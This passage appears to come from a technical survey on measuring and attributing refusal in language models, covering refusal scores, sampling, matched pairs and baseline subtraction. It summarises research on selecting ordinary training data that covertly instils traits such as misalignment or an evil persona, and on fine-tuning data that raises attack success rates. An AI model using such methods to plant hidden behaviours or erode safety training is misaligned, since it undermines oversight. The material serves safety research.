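The score is the logarithm of the total probability of the refusing tokens divided by that of the complying tokens. Different wordings don't compete with each other in this score as long as their tokens are in the same set, because their probabilities are added together. The score covers only one position, so text length has no direct effect on it, but the position has to be the right one. In six models that reason before they answer, Weng and colleagues found that the signal for refusal stayed weak during the reasoning and jumped just before the first word of the visible answer.

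The researchers used the score to find which parts of a model produce refusals. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. They computed the score before and after each part and compared the changes for harmful and harmless prompts. In all 18 chat models they studied, the MLPs together contributed more to refusal than attention did.

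A part of the model that strengthened all sorts of words after harmful prompts could produce the same result. To test this, Weng and colleagues repeated the measurement with 16 matched control vocabularies and divided the increase for refusing words by the median increase for the controls. For MLPs, this ratio was 1.10 in base models and 4.20 in chat models. For attention, it rose from 0.77 to 1.63. The MLPs in chat models therefore strengthen refusing words in particular, although the test can't distinguish refusing from something that usually goes with it, such as an apologetic tone.

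How informative a control is depends on how the researcher chooses it. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, derived a list of 50 "safety tokens" by finding those to which a chat model gave more probability than its base model did, over the course of safe replies to harmful questions. The top ten include "cannot" and "provide", but also "I", "or", "but" and a comma. The researchers then changed the scores of these tokens in the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, and did the same with random tokens:

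| Change | Attack success rate, safety tokens | Attack success rate, random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Raise scores by 5 | 0.5% | 35.0% |
| Block the tokens | 41.5% | 34.0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that safety depends strongly on these few tokens. The first intervention supports this better than the second, which blocked all 50 tokens but raised the success rate by only eight points. This suggests that the model can often avoid a harmful answer without them. The random set of tokens is also a weak control, because most tokens in a large vocabulary are rare. Making a rare token about 150 times likelier may change nothing, while doing the same for "I" and "but" would disrupt almost any text. A better control would use words that are as common as the tested tokens but unrelated to refusal.

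Choosing the words from data can also bring in the subject matter of the prompts. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Weng and colleagues tried three alternatives to their word list. One had "I" as its only refusing token. The other two used the three or eight tokens that best separated refusals from answers in the first eight tokens of real replies. For Llama-3.1-8B, the complying tokens included "Here" but also "sentence", and for Qwen3-8B they included "five" and "three". "Sentence", "five" and "three" probably reflect what the harmless prompts asked for.

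The main findings mostly held when the word list changed. MLPs contributed more than attention in 11 of 12 combinations of model and word list. The size of the signal was less stable. In Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned on, the MLPs' contribution just before the answer ranged from 12.3 to 21.9 depending on the list, so comparing sizes across studies makes little sense unless the studies use the same words.

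A change in the refusal score does not always change how often the model refuses. Weng and colleagues replaced attention outputs for 100 harmless prompts with outputs from matching harmful ones. This raised the number of refusals from 14 to 58 in Gemma4-12B. In Qwen3.5-9B without reasoning, it shifted the refusal score, but the number of refusals stayed at 29.

The invented replies below, all to a request for a phishing email, show where phrase and token scores go wrong. The phrase score uses "I can't" at the start of a reply. The token score counts "I" as refusing and "Sure" and "Here" as complying.

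| Reply | Phrase | First token | Whole reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| "Phishing is a crime, and people lose their savings to it." | missed | missed | refuses |
| "Sure, let me see. Actually, no, this is fraud." | missed | complies | refuses |
| "I can't promise it will work, but try this: ..." | refuses | refuses | complies |
| "I have a draft for you: ..." | missed | refuses | complies |

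More words or tokens would correct some of these errors and introduce others. For example, adding "Phishing" to the refusing tokens would correctly count the second reply as a refusal, but would also count a guide titled "Phishing emails that work" as one.

### Sampling and judging whole answers

The most direct way to estimate $P(R \mid x)$ is to sample many answers from the model and count the refusals. This method needs no list of refusal wordings, and it can catch late refusals if the replies are long enough and the judge evaluates them in full. However, small samples give noisy estimates, and large ones take a lot of compute. If the true refusal rate is 90%, an estimate from 20 samples has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, and reducing that to about one point takes 1,000 samples per prompt.

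Measuring rare behaviour takes even more samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests, more than three million replies per model. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) likewise found more toxic answers among 1,024 samples per request than one would expect from the single most likely reply.

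Angell and colleagues reduced the cost by sampling from a less safe version of the model, $q$, which they made by altering its activations. Each harmful answer then counts in proportion to how much likelier or less likely it is under the original model $p$:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\, \text{harm}(y_i),$$

where $\text{harm}(y_i)$ is 1 if the judge considers answer $y_i$ harmful and 0 otherwise. This matched the estimates from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It estimates harm, though, which is not simply the opposite of refusal. Rewording a request could also change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so even a precise estimate for one prompt may say little about similar ones.

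Counting refusals does not by itself give a gradient, but judged samples can. Differentiating the logarithm of $P(R \mid x)$ gives the average gradient of $S$ over the model's own refusals, and the same holds for all other replies. The log-odds of refusing therefore have the gradient

$$\nabla \log \frac{P(R \mid x)}{1 - P(R \mid x)} = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla S(y \mid x) \,\big|\, y \in R\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla S(y \mid x) \,\big|\, y \notin R\big].$$

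The gradient of an ordinary summed contrast, $\nabla C(x)$, replaces each of these averages with a single text. The result is noisy but correct on average if the two texts are random samples of the model's own refusals and other replies. It may be wrong even on average if they are a handwritten refusal and an email from another source. If the model rarely complies, the reweighting that Angell and colleagues use for probabilities could in principle supply the replies for the second average.

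In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four models 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. A judge model, which can add errors of its own, labelled each reply as refusing, partly complying or complying. Between 18% and 28% of prompts, depending on the model, got more than one label. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply's label matched the label from many samples 92.5% of the time.

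Some of this variation came from the judge rather than the model. Two judges agreed on 89.1% of replies, with a kappa of 0.62, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Labels changed for 32% of Llama 3.1 8B's prompts with one judge and 27.3% with the other. More samples reduce the effect of randomness in the model's replies, but they don't correct a judge's consistent errors, such as counting a warning followed by instructions as a refusal. People need to read some of the replies to find such errors, particularly replies to borderline requests. In Larsen's data, requests for copyrighted text had by far the least stable labels.

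## Comparing examples matched on everything but refusal

Averaging over more pairs cannot remove a confound that shifts every comparison in the same direction, so researchers have to control for it when they choose the pairs. Matching means choosing texts with similar length, wording, topic and authorship, so that refusal is the main difference between them. No single pair can match on all of these, but different kinds of pairs control for different ones.

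### What each kind of pair holds fixed

Log-probability comparisons usually score two completions of the same prompt, so the request is the same but the completions can differ in length and wording.

The alternative is to score one completion after two prompts, as *Safety Offset Learning* does with a fixed refusal. A researcher might score "I can't help with that." after a request for a phishing email and after a request for a party invitation. The completion is identical, so its length and phrasing cannot explain a difference in score. But the prompts differ in topic, and the score may reflect the topic rather than the harm. Using prompts with similar wording reduces this problem. XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, includes one about how to kill a Python process, which a researcher could compare with a question about how to kill a person.

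A crossed design combines the two kinds of pair by scoring a refusing and a helpful completion after both a harmful and a harmless prompt. Here is an invented example with summed log-probabilities:

| Prompt | "I can't help with that." | "Sure, here is a draft email:" | Refusal minus help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a phishing email | −2 | −9 | 7 |
| Write a party invitation | −12 | −4 | −8 |

The top row shows a model that leans towards refusing the harmful request, and the bottom row shows that it leans towards helping with the harmless one. The interaction is the difference between the rows. With $r$ for the refusal, $c$ for the helpful completion, $h$ for the harmful prompt and $b$ for the harmless one, it is

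$$I = \big[S(r \mid h) - S(c \mid h)\big] - \big[S(r \mid b) - S(c \mid b)\big],$$

which is 15 here. Now replace the refusal with a wordier one whose log-probability is 5 lower after both prompts. The contrasts fall to 2 and −13, but the interaction is still 15. Any advantage that a text has after both prompts cancels, whether it comes from length, tokenization or a familiar formula. The same subtraction works for gradients, because the gradient of $I$ is the same combination of the four gradients.

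An advantage that depends on the prompt does not cancel. The example in the table works because its helpful completion names no topic. If that completion were a full phishing email, only the first prompt would make its vocabulary more likely, and the interaction would fall even though the model was no more willing to comply. A short, neutral opening avoids this, but then the score covers only the opening tokens.

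The interaction also removes any general tendency to refuse, because it measures only how differently the model treats harmful and harmless prompts. It is zero for a model that refuses everything, with a contrast of 7 after both prompts, and also for one that refuses nothing, with a contrast of −8 after both. Measuring how much a model refuses overall requires the separate rows as well. The interaction is also noisier than a single contrast. If the four scores have independent errors of equal size, its standard error is 1.4 times as large, so a researcher needs twice as many prompts to get the same precision.

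### The same refusals after harmful and harmless prompts

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) include three of the four cells in a gradient experiment in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*. They asked why models refuse harmless questions that sound risky even when the training data include correct answers to such questions. They argue that gradients from harmful prompts with refusals point in a few shared directions, so their effects add up during training and extend to similar-sounding harmless questions.

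An alternative explanation is that refusals repeat the same phrases, which makes their gradients similar whatever the prompt. To separate the two explanations, Chen and colleagues computed gradients for three groups of 200 examples in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The first group paired harmful prompts with their own refusals. The second paired harmless prompts with the same 200 refusals, randomly shuffled. The third paired the same harmless prompts with their original helpful answers. For all three groups, they used the same version of the model and averaged the loss over tokens.

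They measured how concentrated each group's gradients were by stacking them into a matrix and computing its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$. Each singular value corresponds to one direction, and its square is the part of the gradients' total squared length that lies along that direction. The share in the top ten directions is

$$\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{10} \sigma_j^2}{\sum_{j} \sigma_j^2}.$$

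If 200 gradients of equal size all pointed in unrelated directions, this share would be 5%. They also repeated the measurement after centring, which subtracts the group's average gradient from each example's gradient and so removes whatever all the examples have in common. The results are averages over five random shuffles:

| Group | Share in top ten directions | Share after centring |
|---|---|---|
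| Harmful prompts, refusals | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Harmless prompts, same refusals | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Harmless prompts, helpful answers | 0.29 | 0.24 |

Replacing helpful answers with refusals, with the prompts unchanged, raised the share by 0.28. Replacing harmless prompts with harmful ones, with the refusals unchanged, raised it by another 0.21. The refusal text therefore accounts for 57% of the difference between the top and bottom rows. After centring, it accounts for 0.08 out of 0.35, or 23%. This suggests that much of the text's contribution is a single direction common to all the refusals, and that the part associated with harmful prompts is mostly separate from that direction.

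Centring may not remove all of the effect of repeated text. If half the refusals began "I'm sorry, but" and the other half "I cannot assist", subtracting the average would still leave a strong direction, caused by wording, that separates the two halves. That direction should appear in refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, so it cannot by itself explain why the harmful prompts gave more concentrated gradients.

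Chen and colleagues' experiment lacks a fourth group, harmful prompts with helpful answers, so it can't establish their conclusion that harmful prompts and refusals interact. Harmful prompts might produce concentrated gradients with any completion, perhaps because the prompts resemble one another. If the missing group had a share of 0.50, harmful prompts would raise the share by 0.21 for both kinds of completion, and there would be no interaction. A share near 0.29 would mean that harmful prompts matter only in combination with refusals. Even with all four groups, the answer could depend on the scale, because a share can't go above 1 and equal increases are harder to achieve near that limit.

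The shuffling introduces another difference. Each harmful prompt kept the refusal written for it, which may mention the topic of the request, while a harmless prompt could get a refusal about something else. For example, a question about pancakes could be followed by a refusal to discuss hacking. The unexpected words in that refusal would have large gradients in different directions, making the second group's gradients less concentrated. Shuffling the refusals among the harmful prompts too would show how much of the 0.21 comes from this mismatch. The comparison between the second and third groups may also be confounded by length, because helpful answers are probably longer than refusals and an averaged loss gives shorter texts larger gradients.

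The shared directions seem to have some effect on behaviour. Chen and colleagues removed them from the gradients of risky-sounding harmless examples during training, and measured how often Llama-2-7B-Chat answered such questions in five tests. On average it answered 85.5% after ordinary training, 86.2% when they removed only the average direction of the harmful gradients, and 87.4% when they removed the top ten directions. The gains are small, and they don't show which part of the signal was responsible, because the ten directions include the effects of refusal wording.

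In another test, on 200 harmless questions per model, they used gradients to predict how one training step on harmful examples would change the contrast, which is the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a helpful answer. They then took the step and measured the change. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.24 to 0.37 across the three models. The gradient of the contrast predicted the general tendency but predicted changes on individual questions poorly, unlike the loss predictions that Garima and colleagues tested on a very small network.

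### Minimal pairs with a known source

Chen and colleagues could compare groups of gradients, but they had no independent way to know which training examples had taught the model to refuse. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) created a case where the source is known. They split a training corpus by whether each sentence had a certain property, and trained one model on everything and another only on the sentences without the property. They then checked whether influence scores identified the sentences the second model had never seen.

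The properties were four points of English grammar and a set of facts about the world. The models used the architecture of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. To test what a model had learned, the researchers used minimal pairs, matched sentences that differ by as little as one word, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They kept only pairs where the full model gave the correct sentence a higher summed log-probability and the other model did not. They could be fairly confident that the knowledge tested by these pairs came from the removed sentences.

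They then ranked training sentences by an influence contrast. For a training sentence $z$, a correct sentence $s^+$ and an incorrect one $s^-$, it is

$$\Delta\mathcal{I}(z) = \mathcal{I}(z, s^+) - \mathcal{I}(z, s^-),$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is the influence score. This has the same form as the inner product of a training example's gradient with the gradient of a log-probability contrast, apart from the scaling and curvature corrections in the score. The last column below shows what share of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the property, using the best of three influence methods. The other figures are for the largest grammar models and for a model trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

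| Property | Minimal pair | Accuracy, full data | Accuracy, property removed | Share of top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars" / "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | up to 86% |
| Words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore" / "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | up to 51% |
| Order of question words | "Which girls ran?" / "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | up to 51% |
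| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself" / "The boy hurt herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
| Facts | "Paris is in France" / "Paris is in Germany" | 20.5% | 17.3% | up to 26% |

Influence scores worked best for the property whose removal made little difference to accuracy. The model still mostly chose the right quantifier without the removed sentences, either because the filter missed some sentences with the property or because other sentences provided the same information. A high recovery rate therefore shows that the method finds sentences with the property, but not that they were necessary for the model's accuracy.

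For reflexive pronouns, BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, did far better than any influence method. Its top ten results were all relevant sentences. The two sentences in the pair differ in one word, so comparing their BM25 scores amounts to searching for that word. Anyone tracing refusal with gradients could run the same check. If a search for "can't help with that" finds the same training examples as the gradients do, the gradients have added little.

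Many of the highly ranked sentences without the property were still related to it. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it links a boy with a masculine word. Similarly, an influence method for refusals might give a high rank to an airline's apology for being unable to issue a refund, and it would be hard to tell whether this was an error or the model had learned its way of declining from such text.

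Because the influence contrast needs an incorrect sentence for every correct one, Sindlinger and colleagues also ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence alone. The results were fairly similar for quantifiers, question words and facts, but the contrast was essential for reflexive pronouns and words that need a negative. In those two cases, correctness depends on a relation between words. "Himself" has to match a word such as "boy", and "anymore" needs a negative. On this evidence, a single refusal may be enough to find training examples that contain a stock phrase. Finding the examples that taught a model which requests to refuse probably requires a contrast, because whether a refusal is correct depends on how it relates to the prompt.

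#### Length in pairs that differ by one word

Length affected even these pairs. The extra word in "I'm not playing anymore" lowers its summed log-probability relative to "I'm playing anymore" and tends to raise its mean. The effect was large for models trained on 1.3 billion tokens. The full model preferred the correct sentence in 73% of such pairs by summed log-probability and 95% by mean log-probability. For the model trained without the relevant sentences, the figures were 46% and 87%. The mean thus made this model look as if it had learned the rule, though it had never trained on the identified examples. The tokenizer caused a similar problem with reflexive pronouns by splitting "himself" into two tokens while keeping the other pronouns whole.

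Normalization also affected which training sentences ranked highly. The researchers used cosine similarity to stop large gradients from dominating. With this measure, 22% of the top-ten sentences for facts were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", and most of these fragments mentioned a correct entity. Only 19% of the top-ten sentences mentioned both entities in the fact.

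Short fragments benefit because they contain fewer irrelevant tokens. Suppose one token in a sentence is relevant, its gradient points exactly along the target, and the other tokens have gradients of the same size in unrelated directions. The cosine similarity is then $1/\sqrt{T}$ for a sentence of $T$ tokens, or 0.5 for 4 tokens and 0.2 for 25. The noise model has the opposite bias, against short texts, because every token in it carries some of the shared signal. Which bias matters for refusal depends on where the signal is. If it lies in a few opening tokens, scaling gradients to equal norm would favour one-line refusals over refusals followed by a paragraph of advice, even if both had taught the model equally well.

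The recovery rates should not be applied to refusal, because the models are small and trained from scratch, and the researchers chose properties that a filter could isolate. Refusal is harder to isolate, since a model can encounter people declining requests throughout its pretraining data before it sees any safety examples. A refusal and a compliant answer also differ in nearly every word, so contrasting them introduces many more unrelated differences than contrasting "himself" with "herself" does. Researchers can still follow the same order of work for refusal by removing the suspected source, checking that the behaviour changes, and only then testing whether the scores identify that source.

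### Checking whether the match worked

Researchers often match examples by asking a language model to write pairs with certain features, but the pairs may not have those features. A surface-feature audit measures properties such as length and hedging on each side of the pairs. Puri and Prakash (2026) include one in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, a study of reward models, which score responses and are used to train chat models. They trained two reward models to score harmful advice above sound advice, with 1,000 pairs on either medical or financial questions. Before training, neither model scored the harmful response higher in any of 799 test pairs from eight subject areas. After training, they did so in 88% to 98% of the pairs.

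A model trained on badly matched pairs might have learned to prefer shorter or more confident answers rather than sound ones. Puri and Prakash had the sound responses written separately from the harmful ones, because a model that writes both at once may exaggerate the contrast. They set each response's length and amount of hedging without regard to whether it was harmful. Half the harmful answers advised doing something dangerous and half advised skipping something necessary, so a reward model could not succeed just by favouring caution or action. The test pairs came from a different language model, to rule out the first one's style as an explanation for the results.

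They also trained a control model on 1,000 pairs in which both responses gave sound medical advice and the preferred one was more polite. The control was meant to show what this kind of training does without harmful content. The audit found that its pairs were the least well matched:

| Pairs | Tokens, preferred response | Tokens, other response | Hedging words, preferred response | Hedging words, other response |
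|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, harmful preferred | 221 | 235 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Financial, harmful preferred | 202 | 223 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Control, polite preferred | 139 | 107 | 6.1 | 4.4 |
| Test, harmful listed as preferred | 174 | 179 | 3.4 | 2.6 |

The polite responses were 29% longer and had 37% more hedging words. They contained an exclamation mark in 41% of pairs, and the less polite responses never did. Their content differed too. In one pair about afternoon headaches, the less polite answer mentions caffeine withdrawal and eye strain as possible causes, and the polite one leaves them out. Counting tokens and hedges would miss this, so an audit also requires reading some of the pairs.

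The finding that only harmful training reversed the preference is fairly secure despite the imbalance. The control based on Llama preferred the harmful response in 9.5% of test pairs, up from zero. Hedging could explain part of this increase, since the harmful test responses hedge more and the control's scores had become more sensitive to hedging. The rank correlation between the score difference and the difference in hedging words rose from 0.07 to 0.26. Because this would push the control towards preferring harm, a better-matched control would probably have shown an even larger gap from the harmful models.

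In both the harmful models and the control, the internal representations of harmful and sound responses became much more alike at the token from which the model computes its score. In the Llama models, the angle between them fell from 28 degrees to about 4. Puri and Prakash attribute this convergence to narrow training in general. The results fit that explanation, but the control's learned preference involved length and hedging as well as politeness, so it does not show what training on politeness alone would do.

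A change in the contrast on matched pairs may not appear in the answers a model writes. Puri and Prakash also trained ordinary chat models on the pairs and compared mean log-probabilities. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the harmful response the higher mean in 25% of test pairs before training, in 54% to 56% after training on the harmful responses alone, and in 67% to 71% after DPO. But when the models wrote their own answers to eight open-ended questions, 1.2% to 8% of answers were misaligned after training on the harmful responses alone, and none of 800 were after DPO. DPO moved the contrast further but had no visible effect on the open-ended answers, although the two measures need not agree because they used different questions.

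#### Matching after the fact

When the responses already exist, researchers can restrict the analysis to those that happen to match. This would help with *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026), a study of the downsides of safety training in different languages. Yoon, Park and Ritter gave models harmless questions that sound risky and compared each model's answers with those of a copy with the refusal direction removed. The "safety cost" is how often a judge model finds the copy's answer more helpful, with ties and narrow wins counting for less. In one sample of answers from three models, it was about 32% in English, 36% in Chinese, 41% in Thai and 44% in Korean.

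Outright refusals did not explain all of this. In two of the three question sets, the model and its copy refused about equally often, but the judge still preferred the copy more often in most other languages than in English. When both answered, the most common reasons for a preference were practical detail and coverage. Longer answers tend to have more of both, so a difference in length could explain part of the disparity.

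A length-matched re-analysis recalculates the disparity using only the comparisons in which the two answers are about equally long. In an invented example, the measured loss in helpfulness over all comparisons is 45% in English and 57% in Thai, a gap of 12 points. Among comparisons where the lengths differ by less than 10%, it is 44% and 50%, a gap of 6 points, so half of the original gap is associated with length. Whether that half is an artefact depends on why the lengths differ. If safety training makes Thai answers shorter by cutting useful advice, the missing advice is part of the loss. If the copy repeats itself more in Thai and the judge rewards the repetition, the gap is partly measurement error.

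Yoon and colleagues also tried to match the models themselves. They trained two versions of Qwen3-8B-Base on the same 60,000 examples in six languages, plus 20,000 safety examples for one version and 20,000 ordinary instructions for the other. The safety cost was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in four other languages. This order is the reverse of the one in the three models above, but it agrees with what they found when they removed the refusal direction from a larger Qwen3 model.

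The versions differed in language mix as well as safety training, though the study describes safety training as the only difference. The additional safety data were all in English, while the additional ordinary data covered the six languages. This probably does not explain the result, because extra English data should, if anything, have improved the safety-trained version's English answers and so reduced the decline in answer quality in English, where it was largest. Still, a table comparing the two sets of 20,000 examples by language, length and source would make the claim easier to judge.

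### What matching costs

Matching can exclude most of the data. Of the 7,731 facts in the benchmark that Sindlinger and colleagues used, 3,221 had enough support in their Wikipedia corpus. Only 261 of these passed the next test, which required that the full model had learned the fact and the model trained without the relevant sentences had not. With their other corpus, 601 facts had enough support and 52 passed. The results apply to those facts, which may be unusually easy to learn from a few sentences and unusually hard to guess without them.

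If nearly all refusals in a dataset have fewer than 30 tokens and nearly all compliant answers have more than 100, the only naturally occurring matches on length will be between long refusals and very short answers. A researcher could end up comparing refusals that lecture the user about fraud with one-line answers, neither of which is typical of the model.

Writing new pairs avoids discarding data, but the texts can become unnatural. A refusal padded to 300 words may contain repetition or general advice that the model would never produce, and an email cut to seven tokens barely resembles an email. The randomly assigned refusals in the experiment by Chen and colleagues have the same weakness. Since unexpected tokens have large gradients, a contrast between unnatural texts may mostly locate whatever is unexpected about them. One check is to compare the mean log-probability of the matched texts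 with that of the model's own replies of the same kind. If the matched texts score far lower, the matching has probably introduced a new confound.

The hardest decision is which properties to match. Refusals are short partly because declining takes few words, and they apologise partly because models learn to decline politely. Making the compliant completion equally short and apologetic removes these differences, but some of them may help the model to refuse. In Kim and Kim's experiment, a stock opening changed how many harmless questions a model declined, so giving both completions the same opening would have hidden a real cause of refusal. Researchers should match the opening if they want to find the model's judgement that a request is harmful, but not if they want to find everything that makes the model refuse. Running the comparison both ways shows how much of the located signal depends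 on this choice.

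## Subtracting a baseline from the score

When matched texts are scarce or unnatural, a researcher can keep the existing texts and correct the score instead, usually by subtracting a baseline score obtained with a different model, prompt or set of examples. This removes only what the two scores share.

### What cancels and what stays

Suppose that a completion's summed log-probability is the sum of three terms:

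$$S(y \mid x) = W(y) + T(x, y) + R(x, y).$$

The wording term $W$ measures how predictable the text is regardless of the prompt, so it includes the effects of length, stock phrases, layout and the author's habits. The topic term $T$ measures how much the prompt's subject matter changes the text's probability. The refusal term $R$ reflects the model's tendency to refuse the request. If the model tends to refuse, $R$ is positive for a refusal and negative for a compliant answer.

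This is a simplifying assumption. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, not over causes, and the causes can interact. A model may refuse some topics more readily than others, for example, and then topic and refusal have no separate effects. But the assumption makes it easy to see what each subtraction has to hold constant. Here are invented values for a chat model after a request for a phishing email:

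| Completion | Wording | Topic | Refusal | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | −24 | 0 | +10 | −14 |
| A phishing email | −180 | +40 | −10 | −150 |

The contrast is 136, of which refusal supplies only 20. Wording adds 156, mostly because the email is long, and topic takes away 40.

Suppose the base model has the same wording and topic terms but no tendency to refuse. It gives the two texts −24 and −140, a contrast of 116. Subtracting this from 136 leaves 20. The result is a difference of differences, the safe-minus-unsafe contrast in one model minus the same contrast in the other. DPO training increases this quantity, with its reference model as the baseline.

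A neutral prompt, such as a greeting, provides a baseline without a second model. After a greeting, a refusal and phishing vocabulary are both unlikely, so the texts score −24 and −180, a contrast of 156. Subtracting that from 136 gives −20, which wrongly suggests that the model favours complying. The subtraction removes the effect of wording but not of topic, a weakness it shares with the domain-conditional correction.

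Subtracting the base model's contrast works less well if safety training also taught the model a stock phrase for refusing. Suppose training made "I can't help with that." more likely after every prompt, adding 8 to its log-probability. The contrast rises to 144, and subtracting the base model's 116 leaves 28. Of that 28, 8 comes from the stock phrase, and the subtraction doesn't remove it because the base model never learned the phrase. A model with the same chat training but no safety examples would be a closer baseline, but it wouldn't solve this problem, because the safety examples teach the model both to refuse and how to word the refusal.

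Using both baselines does solve it in this example. With $C$ for the contrast, $x$ for the request and $n$ for the neutral prompt, the corrected score is

$$\big[C_{\text{chat}}(x) - C_{\text{chat}}(n)\big] - \big[C_{\text{base}}(x) - C_{\text{base}}(n)\big].$$

The refusal's formulaic wording raises its log-probability equally after both prompts, so this effect cancels within the first bracket. The effect of the topic cancels between the brackets because it raises the email's log-probability by the same amount in both models.

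| Baseline subtracted | Training taught only refusing | Training also taught the formula |
|---|---|---|
| None | 136 | 144 |
| Base model, same prompt | 20 | 28 |
| Same model, neutral prompt | −20 | −20 |
| Both | 20 | 20 |

This correction combines eight scores, so if their errors are independent and equally large, its standard error is twice that of a single contrast. Like the crossed design for matched pairs, it also removes the effect of any tendency to refuse everything. It is accurate only if the topic has the same effect in both models. For example, if chat training raised the email's topic term from 40 to 44, the result would fall from 20 to 16.

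Length can also affect the score after the subtraction, because small shifts per token add up. A shift of 0.05 per token between the two models, unrelated to refusal, comes to 15 over a 300-token email, compared with the 20 the researcher is looking for. *DavIR* (2023), a method for choosing training data, subtracts a reference model's score and also normalises the result. It adds the same normalisation to DPO, and the resulting score correlated least, of the scores compared, with the difference in length between paired responses.

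### Subtracting the score without a system prompt

A method called Logit-Linear Selection shows that a baseline of this kind can find training data that changes a model's behaviour. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, use it to pick out the preference pairs in an ordinary dataset that will push a model towards a chosen behaviour. They describe the behaviour in a system prompt $s$, an instruction that comes before the conversation, such as one to answer in Spanish. Each pair, with chosen response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$, then gets the score

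$$\big[S(y^+ \mid x, s) - S(y^- \mid x, s)\big] - \big[S(y^+ \mid x) - S(y^- \mid x)\big].$$

The responses and the user's prompt are the same in both brackets, so under the additive model the effects of their wording and topic cancel, and only the effect of the system prompt remains.

Subtracting the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score also removes effects common to both. Suppose the instruction to answer in Spanish lowers the log-probability of a chosen English response from −300 to −420 and that of a rejected English response from −280 to −410. Their separate scores are −120 and −130, mostly because both responses are in English. The difference is +10, which shows that the instruction lowers the chosen response's log-probability by less.

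Aden-Ali and colleagues justify the method by hypothesising that a language model's log-probability for a response is approximately the inner product of two vectors of around 10,000 entries each, one for the system prompt and one for the user's prompt and the response together. Subtracting the log-probability without a system prompt then leaves the inner product of the second vector with the change that the system prompt makes to the first. Most examples are unrelated to the target behaviour, but their scores after the subtraction are still slightly positive or negative. Training on many examples with slightly positive scores should move the model in the same direction as the system prompt would.

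This prediction needs further assumptions, which Syla and Li (2026) set out in lecture notes on the work. Fine-tuning must mainly change the model's default state (its state with no system prompt) and leave the vectors for prompts and responses nearly fixed. For a selection made with one model to work on another, the two models must also have similar vectors.

The experiments support the prediction. Models trained on the selected pairs answered in Spanish even though the data contained no Spanish, and other system prompts produced a preference for an animal or the persona of an evil ruler. The researchers had filtered out examples directly related to the target, so obvious subject matter is unlikely to explain these results.

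In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) applied the method to sycophancy and misalignment. They scored 740,000 pairs with a small model, OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, and for each trait kept the 25,000 pairs with the highest length-normalised scores. DPO on these pairs strengthened the trait more than DPO on random pairs did. This comparison rules out preference training in general as the cause, but it does not show how much the subtraction contributes, which would require a comparison with pairs chosen by the score without the baseline subtracted.

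The method seems to work less well on single responses. Aden-Ali and colleagues expected this, because datasets of single responses tend to be less varied. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) used a single-response version and a related method. Both were more successful at instilling preferences than at instilling open-ended behaviours.

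Neither Aden-Ali and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues targeted refusal. A system prompt such as "Politely refuse harmful requests" would make refusals more likely, but also apologies and cautious advice, so all three would score higher. One remedy would be to replace the empty baseline with a system prompt that asks for the same polite, cautious tone but tells the model to help.

### Subtracting gradients

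A base model is fixed, like DPO's reference model, so subtracting its score doesn't change the gradient of the contrast. Rankings of parameters and training examples by that gradient therefore stay the same, with all their confounds. A baseline can correct these rankings only if it has its own gradient, as it does when it is the score of the model being studied, given a different prompt or other texts.

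The two-sided score in *What is in Your Safe Data?* takes its baseline from other texts. With $g(z)$ for the gradient of a training example, and $g_{\text{harm}}$ and $g_{\text{safe}}$ for the two anchors, the average gradients of harmful and safe answers to the same requests, it is

$$\text{score}(z) = g(z) \cdot g_{\text{harm}} - g(z) \cdot g_{\text{safe}}.$$

The researchers derived the harmful anchor from only ten examples about illegal activities. They normalised the ten-token gradients because short texts otherwise dominated the ranking.

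With the harmful anchor alone, fine-tuning on the 100 lowest-ranked examples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, gave an attack success rate of 53.1%, even higher than the 46.6% for the 100 highest-ranked. Adding the safe anchor lowered the figure for the lowest-ranked examples to 3.8%, well below the 13.0% for random examples. On another dataset, Dolly, it fell from 47.9% to 17.5%, still above the 8.2% for random examples, although results varied a lot between runs.

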